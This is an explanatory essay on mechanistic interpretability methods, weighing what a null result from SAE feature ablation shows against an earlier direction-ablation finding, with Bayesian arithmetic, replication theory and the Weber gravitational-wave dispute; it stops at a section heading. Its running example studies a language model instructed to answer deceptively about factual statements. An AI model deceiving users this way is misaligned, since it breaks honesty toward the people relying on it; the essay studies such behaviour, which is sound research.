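# When a causal finding fails to replicate under a different intervention: learned features, null results and what they show about a mechanism

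## One causal finding, two ways of intervening

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks and try to restate them as algorithms a person can follow. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In a neural network, the parts are internal variables, which are the quantities the network computes between input and output. To test whether a behaviour depends on one of these variables, researchers intervene by changing the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass along) or its weights, then see how the output changes.

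Researchers often retest a causal finding with a different intervention. Sometimes the second test gives a null result, meaning that it finds no effect distinguishable from zero or from that of a control. The claimed mechanism may not exist, or the second intervention may have missed it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of intervention on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. Earlier researchers had found a "truth direction" in such models, a line through activation space along which true and false statements separate. Removing that direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation into a few "features" from a dictionary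 of thousands. Switching off the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth direction flipped only 6.8% of answers, and switching off 16 random features flipped 0.7%.

There are two opposite ways to interpret these numbers. One is that the truth direction was oversold, because if the model really used a truth variable, switching off the features that represent truth should have changed about as many answers. The other is that the 16 features represent the direction poorly, so the shortfall comes from the autoencoder. A different set of 16 features from the same dictionary flipped 12.1% of answers in the same model, which supports the second interpretation. Still, 12.1% is below 18.1%, and even 18.1% leaves most answers unchanged.

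Strictly, 6.8% against 0.7% is a weak effect, not a null result. But which of the two a researcher reports depends on sample size. With 50 statements, those rates would mean three or four flips against none or one, a difference that no ordinary significance test would detect.

In other experiments, the effect of switching off learned features has ranged from almost nothing to a large loss of accuracy. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, switching off a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), however, switching off nine features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while switching off equally active control features left it at 93.6% on average. Across tasks and types of autoencoder, the losses ranged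 from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Feature ablation can therefore work, but researchers can't assume that it worked in a given case.

### What each intervention does to an activation

Most of these experiments act on the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a vector at each token position, written $h$ below, that every layer reads from and adds to.

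Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves some of its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt with those activations pasted in and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model the test can locate. These two differ in the landmark but share a language and a kind of question, so patching between them cannot locate the parts that handle either of those.

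Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on a different input, so resample ablation is a form of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They prefer values from real prompts over either, partly because those values tend to keep the network closer to states it normally enters.

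Direction ablation applies the same idea to a direction. For a vector $v$ of length one,

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$. Projecting out $v$ sets that number to exactly zero, whatever had contributed to it, and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Later layers can write the component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction fitted at layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers of the model.

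Steering adds where ablation removes: $h' = h + \alpha d$, with a direction $d$ and a strength $\alpha$ of either sign.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly the encoder detects that feature on the current token. The values $z_i$ are usually nonnegative and mostly zero. The term $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. This error can be large, and Tiwari and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.21 for the SAE in the truth experiment.

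To switch off a set $S$ of features, one subtracts what they contributed:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

This form leaves $e$ in place. Some experiments instead feed the network the edited reconstruction, which also deletes $e$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the measured effect then includes both the edit and the damage from a faulty reconstruction. A more general edit, which *AbsTopK* (2025) presents alongside direction ablation, clamps $z_i$ to any chosen constant. Ablation is the case where the constant is zero.

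A transcoder is related to the SAE. It approximates a layer's output from the layer's input, so that its sparse features can be used in place of the layer.

Direction ablation and feature ablation are different interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a "hard" intervention as one that fixes a variable at a constant and overrides whatever normally computes it. Both ablations do something like this, but direction ablation fixes $v \cdot h$, while feature ablation fixes a handful of the $z_i$, which are outputs of a separately trained encoder. A retest with features relies on the hypothesis that these quantities stand for the same internal variable. Here, the original intervention is the one that produced the finding, and a proxy intervention is a different one that a researcher uses in its place, on the assumption that it acts on the same variable.

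### Sufficient, necessary, and correctly named

"This direction causes the behaviour" can mean that the direction is sufficient (changing it alone produces the behaviour), that it is necessary (the behaviour disappears without it), or that it represents the variable the researcher named (truth, for instance, rather than something correlated with truth). Papers switch between these meanings, and a retest of one may not be evidence about another.

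Steering gives evidence about whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation about whether it is necessary. Patching can test either, depending on the direction. Pasting activations from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into a normal run shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can have one property without the other. If a component C fires only when both A and B are on, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If C fires when either is on, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone has no effect.

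Suppose steering a set of features produces a behavior, and a later researcher switches those features off and sees no change in the behavior. The two results are compatible if either those features or others can produce the behavior, because the steered features are then sufficient but not necessary. The null result counts only against the claim that they are necessary, which the steering experiment didn't test.

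In practice, necessity is a matter of degree. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the fitted direction cut the behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data (a 57% fall) and from 23 to 5 in the other (78%). Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating one sentiment direction removed a similar share, 76%, of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Both results support the claim that most of the behaviour depends on the direction, but not the stronger claim that the behaviour requires it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

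Neither kind of test settles what the variable is. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), patching in SAE features for disgust often changed the model's answer to anger, so the features had a causal effect but their label was at best incomplete. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point with refusal, a model's declining to carry out a harmful request. If changing an activation changes refusal, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that this is the refusal mechanism. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction for positive and negative feeling lowered three models' accuracy at reading sentiment by 5 to 37 points, compared with less than one point for random directions. The paper similarly describes this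 as evidence about a direction and not about a circuit.

The truth experiment has the same difficulty. Tiwari and colleagues also switched off 16 features that ranked high both for alignment with the truth probe and for influence on the answer. On 800 statements, this changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and the model became no more accurate. The missing variable could equally be described as "evidence for answering True". If that description is better, someone who searches for features about factual accuracy could choose a proxy intervention that seems appropriate but doesn't affect the variable.

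### Repeating the method and repeating the hypothesis

Sciences concerned with replication distinguish direct from conceptual replication. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) defines a direct replication as one that repeats an experiment with few or no changes to check the finding, and a conceptual replication as one that tests the same hypothesis with different methods, stimuli or populations to see whether the finding generalises. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) defines direct replication more broadly, so that it can include deliberate changes to the implementation if the design and hypothesis stay the same. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) had to aim for conceptual replication of earlier training experiments because it used a newer architecture, though it reused the original code and data where possible.

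Fitting the direction again on new data and projecting it out again is a direct replication. The two halves of the data in *From Behavior to Mechanism* amount to one, and they agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 between the two fitted directions (1 would mean identical directions). If the second half had shown no effect, we would naturally have suspected that the original finding was due to chance or a quirk of the prompts. A successful replication shows only that the intervention reliably has its effect, because an artifact of the intervention would replicate too.

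Intervening on SAE features instead of the direction makes the replication conceptual rather than direct. If the results agree, they support the finding more strongly than a direct replication would, because two different methods are less likely to share an artifact. A failure seems at first to be weaker evidence against the finding, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the features may not represent the same variable.

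There are cases in between. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) keeps the method and retrains only the SAE from a different random seed, then asks whether ablating the matching feature in the new dictionary has the effect the first ablation had. It scores the pair by

$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

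where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in output from the first and second ablation, summed over a set of images. A second effect in the same direction at half the size scores 0.25 and just passes. Extra changes that the first ablation did not produce count against the pair as much as missing ones.

One can roughly apply that rule to the truth experiment by treating the flip rates as effects that point the same way. The 16 features nearest the truth direction then score about 0.39 against the direction ablation, and the other 16 score about 0.11. The replication fails with one set of features and passes with the other, although the model and dictionary are the same.

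### What makes an intervention "stronger"

Researchers often describe direction ablation as stronger than feature ablation. "Stronger" is useful here if it means that the intervention removes or controls more of the named variable. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call this completeness, and distinguish it from selectivity, which is how little the intervention disturbs anything else. To measure both, they train separate classifiers to predict properties from the activation, and compare the predictions before and after the edit. A complete intervention leaves the classifier unable to detect the target property or, if it was meant to substitute a new value, makes the classifier predict that value with certainty. A selective intervention leaves the predictions of other properties unchanged. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the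 two, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well just by being perfectly selective.

They tested six methods on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a blank for the verb. Each method was meant to change whether the model represented the subject as singular or plural, without affecting how it represented the number of the nearer noun, "keys". Every method involved a trade-off between these two goals. Methods that removed a property were far less reliable than methods that substituted a different value. Direction ablation and feature ablation both remove properties, so on this evidence neither should automatically be used to judge the other's results, although the evidence is narrow because it comes from one grammatical task in BERT.

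A stronger intervention is therefore not necessarily more trustworthy. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful intervention may do more collateral damage, making it unclear whether the output changed because of the target property or because of the damage. But Canby and colleagues found that the more reliable interventions also changed the model's behaviour more, so a weaker, incomplete intervention can have little effect even where the mechanism is real.

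Completeness is also harder to check than it looks, because a probe's reading can change more under an intervention that affects the model's answers less. When Tiwari and colleagues switched off features that only their truth probe relied on, the probe's reading changed by 0.24 in relative terms, against 0.05 for features that the probe shared with the model. With sets of 16 features, switching off the probe-only features flipped 6% of the model's answers, against 13% for the shared ones.

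For a null result in a retest to be evidence about the mechanism, the second method must at least act on the variable that the original intervention changed, and change enough of it that the behaviour would have changed if it depended on that variable.

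## How much a failed replication should lower confidence

A null result should lower confidence in a mechanism only to the extent that the test would have shown an effect if the mechanism were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the mechanism is real. The sensitivity $s$ of a test is the probability that it shows an effect if $M$ is true, and its false-positive rate $a$ is the probability that it shows one if $M$ is false. A null result therefore has probability $1-s$ if $M$ is true and $1-a$ if $M$ is false, so

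$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{null})}{P(\neg M \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)} \times \frac{1-s}{1-a}$$

The odds of the mechanism before the retest are $P(M)/P(\neg M)$. A null result multiplies those odds by $(1-s)/(1-a)$, and an effect multiplies them by $s/a$.

Suppose a researcher first thinks a proposed mechanism is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. An intervention with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 then gives a positive result, which multiplies the odds by 16 and raises confidence to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The researcher retests with a proxy intervention that has the same false-positive rate, and finds nothing. If the proxy's sensitivity is 0.3, the null result multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, which lowers them to about 2.95 and confidence to about 75%. If its sensitivity is 0.95, the factor is 0.05/0.95, which lowers the odds to about 0.21 and confidence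 to about 17%.

| Sensitivity of the retest | Confidence after a null result | Confidence after an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

With this prior, a single null result makes the mechanism more likely false than true only if the test's sensitivity is above about 0.76. Finding an effect is strong evidence for the mechanism even at a sensitivity of 0.3, because a test with a low false-positive rate rarely shows an effect by accident. So it can be reasonable for a low-sensitivity retest to change confidence a lot if it succeeds but only a little if it fails.

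The false-positive rate matters too, and it can be much higher than the significance threshold, because an intervention that disturbs the model broadly may change the behaviour whether or not the mechanism exists. If the sensitivity is 0.95 and the false-positive rate is 0.5, an effect multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by only 1.9. A null result still divides them by ten, since even a damaging intervention did not change the behaviour. In Canby and colleagues' terms, low completeness tends to reduce $s$ and low selectivity tends to raise $a$. A null result is therefore more informative than an effect when the intervention is broad, and the reverse is true when it is precise but incomplete.

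Each further failure multiplies the odds by another factor. In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) give the example of a researcher's admirer, who starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a finding is true. After ten failed replications of varying quality, with factors between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1. The admirer should now think the finding is probably false, even though no single failure was close to decisive.

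### Why a proxy intervention often has low sensitivity

A test's sensitivity depends partly on its statistical power, which increases with the number of statements tested. If the truth experiment had used 50 statements in each condition, a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would have detected the difference between the aligned and the random features only about 9% of the time. A null result would then lower a confidence of 0.80 to no less than about 0.78.

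More data won't help if the proxy doesn't do what the researcher assumes. Four things have to be true before a real mechanism shows up in a retest:

- The proxy acts on the variable that the original intervention changed.
- It removes enough of that variable to matter.
- The rest of the network doesn't compensate for the loss.
- The measure of behaviour responds to the change that results.

Suppose each of these four conditions holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All four then hold with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If the retest always shows an effect when they all hold, and otherwise shows one only at the false-positive rate of 0.05, its sensitivity is about 0.44. A null result then lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.70. For a sensitivity of 0.95, each condition would have to hold with a probability of nearly 0.99.

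The value of 0.8 and the assumption of independence are only illustrative. Badly chosen features probably also remove too little of the variable, and when failures coincide like this, all four conditions hold more than 41% of the time. The probability could also be below 41% if removing more of a variable causes more compensation. With each condition at 0.8, the joint probability can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

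The philosopher William Wimsatt uses the same arithmetic in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) to explain why scientists should distrust long derivations. If each of $m$ steps fails independently with probability $p_0$, the whole derivation succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)^m$. Wimsatt points out that when any link in a chain might fail, the chain is more likely to fail than its weakest link, despite the saying that it is as strong as that link. So a researcher who finds that the most doubtful assumption behind a proxy is 80% secure hasn't shown that the retest is 80% sensitive.

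### The assumptions behind a null result

Philosophers know this problem as the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. A theory $T$ rarely predicts an observation $O$ by itself. It does so together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, such as the assumption that an instrument measures what it is supposed to. If $O$ doesn't occur, what follows logically is

$$\neg T \ \text{ or } \ \neg A_1 \ \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } \ \neg A_n$$

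Logic alone doesn't identify whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false. Earp and Trafimow give two cases where the auxiliary assumption was false. When planets weren't where Newton's theory predicted, he correctly blamed undiscovered bodies. In the 1960s, social psychologists found that people's attitudes didn't predict their behaviour, which threatened a central concept of their field. Martin Fishbein traced the problem to how researchers measured attitudes, and after they improved the measurement, studies usually found strong correlations between attitudes and behaviour.

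Probability, unlike logic, can divide the blame for a null result between the mechanism and the conditions. Most of the blame falls on whatever was least secure beforehand. In the example with four conditions at 0.8, a null result lowers confidence in the mechanism from 0.80 to 0.70 and confidence that all four conditions held from 0.41 to 0.12, so the researcher has mostly learned something about the proxy. If each condition had a probability of 0.99, the same result would lower confidence in the mechanism from 0.80 to 0.14 and confidence that all four conditions held from 0.96 to 0.83.

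In interpretability, the auxiliary assumptions often go unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions they think each common method needs to support a causal claim. For activation patching, they include "pathway exclusivity" (patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits) and "metric sufficiency" (the behavioural measure reflects the causal property of interest). For SAEs, they include the assumptions that the dictionary recovers the model's own feature basis rather than an arbitrary one, and that it captures every causally relevant feature. For probing with ablation, they include "intervention completeness" (the ablation removes the whole representation of the concept).

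Lin and Liu wrote this list mainly for researchers who report positive effects, but the four conditions for a sensitive retest closely resemble its assumptions. Having the right variable corresponds to their assumption about dictionaries, and removing enough of it corresponds to intervention completeness. The absence of compensation corresponds roughly to pathway exclusivity, and a responsive measure corresponds to metric sufficiency. They apply the point to null results once, in a table of validation metrics, where they note that ablation can have no effect because the representation is distributed, not because the structure is absent.

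In a sample of ten well-known papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section dedicated to these assumptions, although six discussed them partially. None included what the audit counted as a full test of whether its causal claim could be false. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this sample is small and hand-picked. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show much about what the full papers contain. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, readers who want to estimate the sensitivity of a published retest will often have to work out the assumptions themselves.

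### When independent methods agree, and when they conflict

Retesting with a different method adds assumptions that might be false. The usual reason to do it anyway is that different methods have different weaknesses. Wimsatt calls a result "robust" if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it, and he considers this the common theme in how scientists tell real things from artifacts. He shows that adding parallel methods lowers the chance of failure, whereas adding serial steps raises it. If each of $m$ independent methods misses a real effect with probability $p_0$, all of them miss it with probability only $p_0^m$.

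Several weak tests can together be as informative as one fairly strong test. If the mechanism is real, four independent proxies, each with a sensitivity of 0.44, have about a 90% chance of producing at least one effect. If it isn't, they still have about a 19% chance, so one success out of four is weaker evidence than one out of one. If none of the four produces an effect, confidence falls from 0.80 to about 0.33.

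This calculation depends on the tests being independent, and Wimsatt warns of an "illusory robustness" when researchers wrongly presume independence. Suppose all four retests use one SAE, and there is a 20% chance that its dictionary doesn't represent the variable at all. The other three conditions still each hold with probability 0.8, independently in each test. Four null results then leave confidence at about 0.50 instead of 0.33. Further null results with that dictionary can never bring it below about 0.44, because they can't rule out that the dictionary lacks the variable. A test with a second, independently trained dictionary would be more informative than a fifth test with the first, although the two dictionaries aren't fully independent if both training runs miss the same kinds of variable.

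Successful retests can share an error too. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, which makes agreement between them less impressive. The truth experiment had a similar problem, because its features were chosen for their alignment with the truth direction. If that direction had actually tracked a tendency to answer "True", the nearest features would probably have done so too, and both interventions would have identified the same wrong variable. Stegenga also cites a historical study by Nicolas Rasmussen, in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopes all showed a structure in bacteria that biologists now regard as an artifact. The philosophers of science Sylvia Culp and Robert Hudson have disputed Rasmussen's account.

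Stegenga's main complaint is about disagreement between methods, which he thinks is normal. He distinguishes two kinds. Evidence is inconsistent when one method supports a hypothesis and another supports its negation. It is incongruous when the methods produce results in such different terms that relating them to the same hypothesis requires further assumptions. Both occur in interpretability. One intervention may change a behaviour that another does not affect, and one paper may report the share of answers flipped while another reports the change in a probe's reading.

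Stegenga's example is the transmission of influenza. Clinicians believed it spread by contact, because outbreaks didn't travel long distances and staff rarely caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Many virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal experiments and the spread of infection on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. In 2007 the UK Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga objects that it had no principled method for weighing that evidence. He concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

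The likelihood-ratio rule only partly supplies the method that Stegenga says is missing. It combines results from any number of independent tests, whatever they measure, by multiplying their factors. But it needs values of $s$ and $a$ for each test, and people who disagree about the mechanism will usually disagree about those too. For example, a defender of the truth direction will say that SAE features have a sensitivity of 0.3, while a sceptic will say 0.9. The rule shows where they disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* proposes more detailed rules for how modellers and experimenters should update on new results, but such rules also need conditional probabilities as inputs.

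"Worse than useless" seems too strong, though. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to Stegenga with cases from clinical research and defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. That fits Wimsatt's original procedure, whose last step is to analyse and explain any disagreement between the methods. On this view, conflicting results from two interventions give researchers a reason to measure the sensitivities they had been guessing at, but the view doesn't specify what they should believe until they have done so.

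### The objection that nothing could refute the claim

This reasoning may sound too convenient for whoever made the original claim. An effect from a feature ablation counts as confirmation by a second method, while a null result can be blamed on a bad dictionary, badly chosen features or compensation by the network. Earp and Trafimow quote the philosopher Imre Lakatos to the effect that, with enough imagination, a defender can permanently save any theory by adjusting the background knowledge around it. If a claim about a mechanism is defended this way against every null result, it no longer predicts anything about interventions.

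In *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, Pashler and Harris (2012) argue that conceptual replication combined with publication bias can produce a literature that appears to confirm phenomena that don't exist. They were answering psychologists who thought the shortage of direct replications in their field didn't matter, because conceptual replications were common and tested a phenomenon even better. Doyen and colleagues, whom Earp and Trafimow quote, explain that the problem arises because there is "no such thing" as a conceptual failure to replicate. Researchers publish when a different method finds an effect, but when it finds nothing, they can attribute the failure to the change of method and leave the original claim unchallenged.

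Leaving null results unpublished can badly mislead readers. Suppose ten teams independently retest a mechanism that doesn't exist, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05. The chance that at least one of them finds an effect is about 40%. Suppose exactly one does and publishes, while the other nine blame poor dictionaries and don't publish. By the rule, a reader who assumes a sensitivity of 0.3 and sees only the successful conceptual replication goes from 0.80 confidence to 0.96. If that reader had seen all ten results, their confidence should have fallen to about 0.61. Each of the nine teams was right that its own null result was weak evidence, but together the nine outweigh the one positive result.

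This objection is right that low sensitivity is never a reason to leave a null result unreported. It is also right that estimating the sensitivity after seeing the result is dangerous, because by then everyone knows which estimate would rescue the claim.

To dismiss a null result entirely, a defender of the mechanism has to say that the retest's sensitivity was equal to its false-positive rate. But then $s/a$ would have been 1, and finding an effect would not have supported the mechanism either. So the defender can't claim both that an effect would have been evidence for the mechanism and that the null result is uninformative. They can claim that the sensitivity was low, say 0.3, in which case one null result lowers confidence a little and repeated independent null results lower it a lot. Someone who writes down the sensitivity before running the retest can't adjust it afterwards.

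The second answer is that an excuse is itself a claim that researchers can test without assuming anything about the disputed mechanism. Fishbein, for example, blamed faulty measurement of attitudes, and the prediction came out right once psychologists measured them better. If better measurement had made no difference, his excuse would have failed.

The standard also applies to the original method. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* makes this point in its full title, which adds "And Originals Don't?" to a 2025 paper's call for valid methods in replications. A retest may use a better method than the original. Doyen and colleagues, who failed to reproduce a famous effect on walking speed, timed walkers with laser beams, while the original study relied on people with stopwatches. Earp and Trafimow say that replacing an auxiliary assumption with a better one should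 make a replication more convincing.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

Testing an excuse independently is hard when nobody has ever detected the thing in question. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars that a passing wave would set vibrating. He counted a detection when two widely separated bars responded at the same moment. His detection rate was about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity suggested. Six other groups tried to detect the waves and found nothing.

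The sociologist Harry Collins followed this dispute and drew from it an argument he called the experimenters' regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, the argument is that a correct result is one that a properly working apparatus gives, but a properly working apparatus is one that gives correct results. If gravitational waves were reaching the Earth as Weber said, the six groups had built poor detectors; otherwise, Weber had. To decide which detectors worked, physicists seemed to need to know already whether the waves were arriving, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins thinks scientists break this circle by negotiating among themselves, not by applying a formal criterion.

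A feature ablation can face the same regress. Judging whether it works by whether it detects real mechanisms requires knowing whether this mechanism is real, which is the question in dispute.

The physicists addressed this problem by calibrating their detectors. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber couldn't detect such pulses with his apparatus, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The pulses gave an estimate of $s$ that didn't depend on whether gravitational waves existed. The groups also exchanged data and analysis programs to check one another's results. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced spurious coincidences, and he had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

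Physicists tested at least two of Weber's explanations for other groups' failure to replicate his results. He suggested that a bar might hold stored energy that a gravitational wave could release, which would make it far more sensitive than the standard theory implied. Ronald Drever and colleagues looked for this amplification in their own detector by injecting pulses too weak to register. Over two months, none became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first should use up the stored energy and so produce a larger response than the last. They found no significant change. This was strong evidence against the proposed mechanism in Drever's bar, though someone could still have argued that Weber's bar was different.

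Weber also defended his use of a nonlinear algorithm, while his critics mostly used a linear one. He conceded that theirs was better at finding short pulses, but argued that the real waves came in longer pulses, for which his was better. If he was right, calibrating with short pulses would have measured the sensitivity to the wrong signal. But the critics had also run his preferred procedure on their own data and still found nothing. Two of them, Kafka and Schnupp, built an experiment as similar to Weber's as they could, applied both a linear algorithm and an approximation of his, and saw no sign of the effect. By 1975, physicists generally agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

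Collins and the philosopher Allan Franklin disagree about how much of this the calibration achieved. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Franklin as holding that calibration is a reasonable way to validate how an experiment produces its results, independently of how anyone interprets them. For Franklin, the critics simply had better evidence. Collins replies that the electrostatic pulses needn't have ended the argument. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by disputing whether they mimic a gravitational wave. Weber could even have refused calibrations that used the gravitational pull of nearby moving masses, on the grounds that this too differs from a wave that has travelled across space. Collins denies having argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

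Franklin grants part of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, where he describes the gravitational-wave case as atypical because in most physics experiments nobody doubts that the substitute signal is adequate. Where there is doubt, he says, physicists work hard to establish its adequacy. He contrasts the gravitational-wave case with another of Collins's, in which a researcher struggled to build copies of a type of laser. The regress did not arise there because everyone agreed on what a working laser could do, such as vaporise concrete. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a position between Collins's and Franklin's, treating the dispute as both social and evidential. The experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but physicists also had good reasons to find one side more credible than the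 other.

Collins seems right that calibration couldn't force Weber to give in. No test can, for the reason Duhem and Quine gave. But that is a high standard. Each time Weber refused, he would have had to make a more specific claim about how real waves differed from the substitute, which would have been easier to test. Drever's experiment shows how such a test could go.

The calibrated null results counted against bursts as strong and frequent as those Weber reported, but not against general relativity's prediction that gravitational waves exist. Physicists went on to build more sensitive detectors. In 1982, after a 440-day search, Brown and colleagues reported an upper limit on how often pulses above a given strength could be arriving. Similarly, a null result of known sensitivity can limit how large a part a variable plays in a neural network's behaviour, but it can't show that the variable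 plays no part.

Researchers who study networks can calibrate the proxy by testing it on a case where they already know the effect. Collins's question about whether the substitute is enough like the real case applies here too. If switching off SAE features reliably changes which language a model answers in, the method works for language. Whether it also works for truth depends on whether the SAE's dictionary represents truth equally well.

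## What removing learned features takes out and what it leaves

Feature ablation removes only what the chosen features contribute to an activation, so the rest of the activation can still carry a variable such as truth. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes the procedure. The researcher runs the residual-stream activation $h$ through the SAE's encoder, which gives the strength $z_i$ of every feature. They set the strengths of the chosen features to zero and decode the edited list. Then they add back the reconstruction error $e$, computed from the unedited activation, and let the network continue from the result, which is $h$ minus the chosen features' contribution.

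Suppose an earlier direction ablation found that a behaviour depends on $c = v \cdot h$, the extent of the activation along a direction $v$. The SAE splits this number into four parts:

$$c = \sum_{i \in S} z_i (v \cdot d_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} z_i (v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot b + v \cdot e$$

Direction ablation sets the whole sum to zero, while feature ablation removes only the part that comes from the chosen features $S$. The later layers still receive the full contributions along $v$ from the other features, the constant and the error. A researcher who has both $v$ and the SAE can compute all four parts on every prompt before ablating anything.

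A decoder direction $d_i$ rarely points exactly along $v$, so switching off its feature also removes a component orthogonal to $v$, which direction ablation would leave alone. Feature ablation can therefore remove too little of the variable while also removing things it should have left in place.

### A constructed example

Say that $c = 10$ on some prompt. The chosen features carry 6 of this, other features carry 2, the error carries 2 and the constant carries nothing. Let the probability of the behaviour be a logistic function of $c$, an S-shaped curve that here crosses one half at $c = 3$:

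$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(c-3)}}$$

(The $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the reconstruction error.) Without any intervention, the behaviour is almost certain. Feature ablation removes 60% of the variable, which leaves $c = 4$ and lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, to 0.88. Direction ablation removes all of it, which leaves $c = 0$ and lowers the probability by nearly 100 percentage points, to about 0.002.

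| Carried by the chosen features | Left after feature ablation | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

Many experiments record only the model's most likely answer. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, counted a flip when the model's preference between "True" and "False" changed sign. At $c = 4$ the behaviour is still the most likely output, so this kind of experiment would find no change, even if it tested many such prompts. Measuring the log-odds of the behaviour, which equal $2(c-3)$, would reveal the ablation's effect. They fall from 14 to 2, which is 60% of the fall to −6 that direction ablation causes. Real networks won't follow this curve exactly, but counting changed answers can hide a large partial effect in them too.

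For the same reason, prompts that express a concept very strongly may be the worst for detecting that its features matter. On a prompt where $c$ is only 5 and the chosen features again carry 60% of it, ablating them leaves 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.12.

### Leaving the error out of both runs

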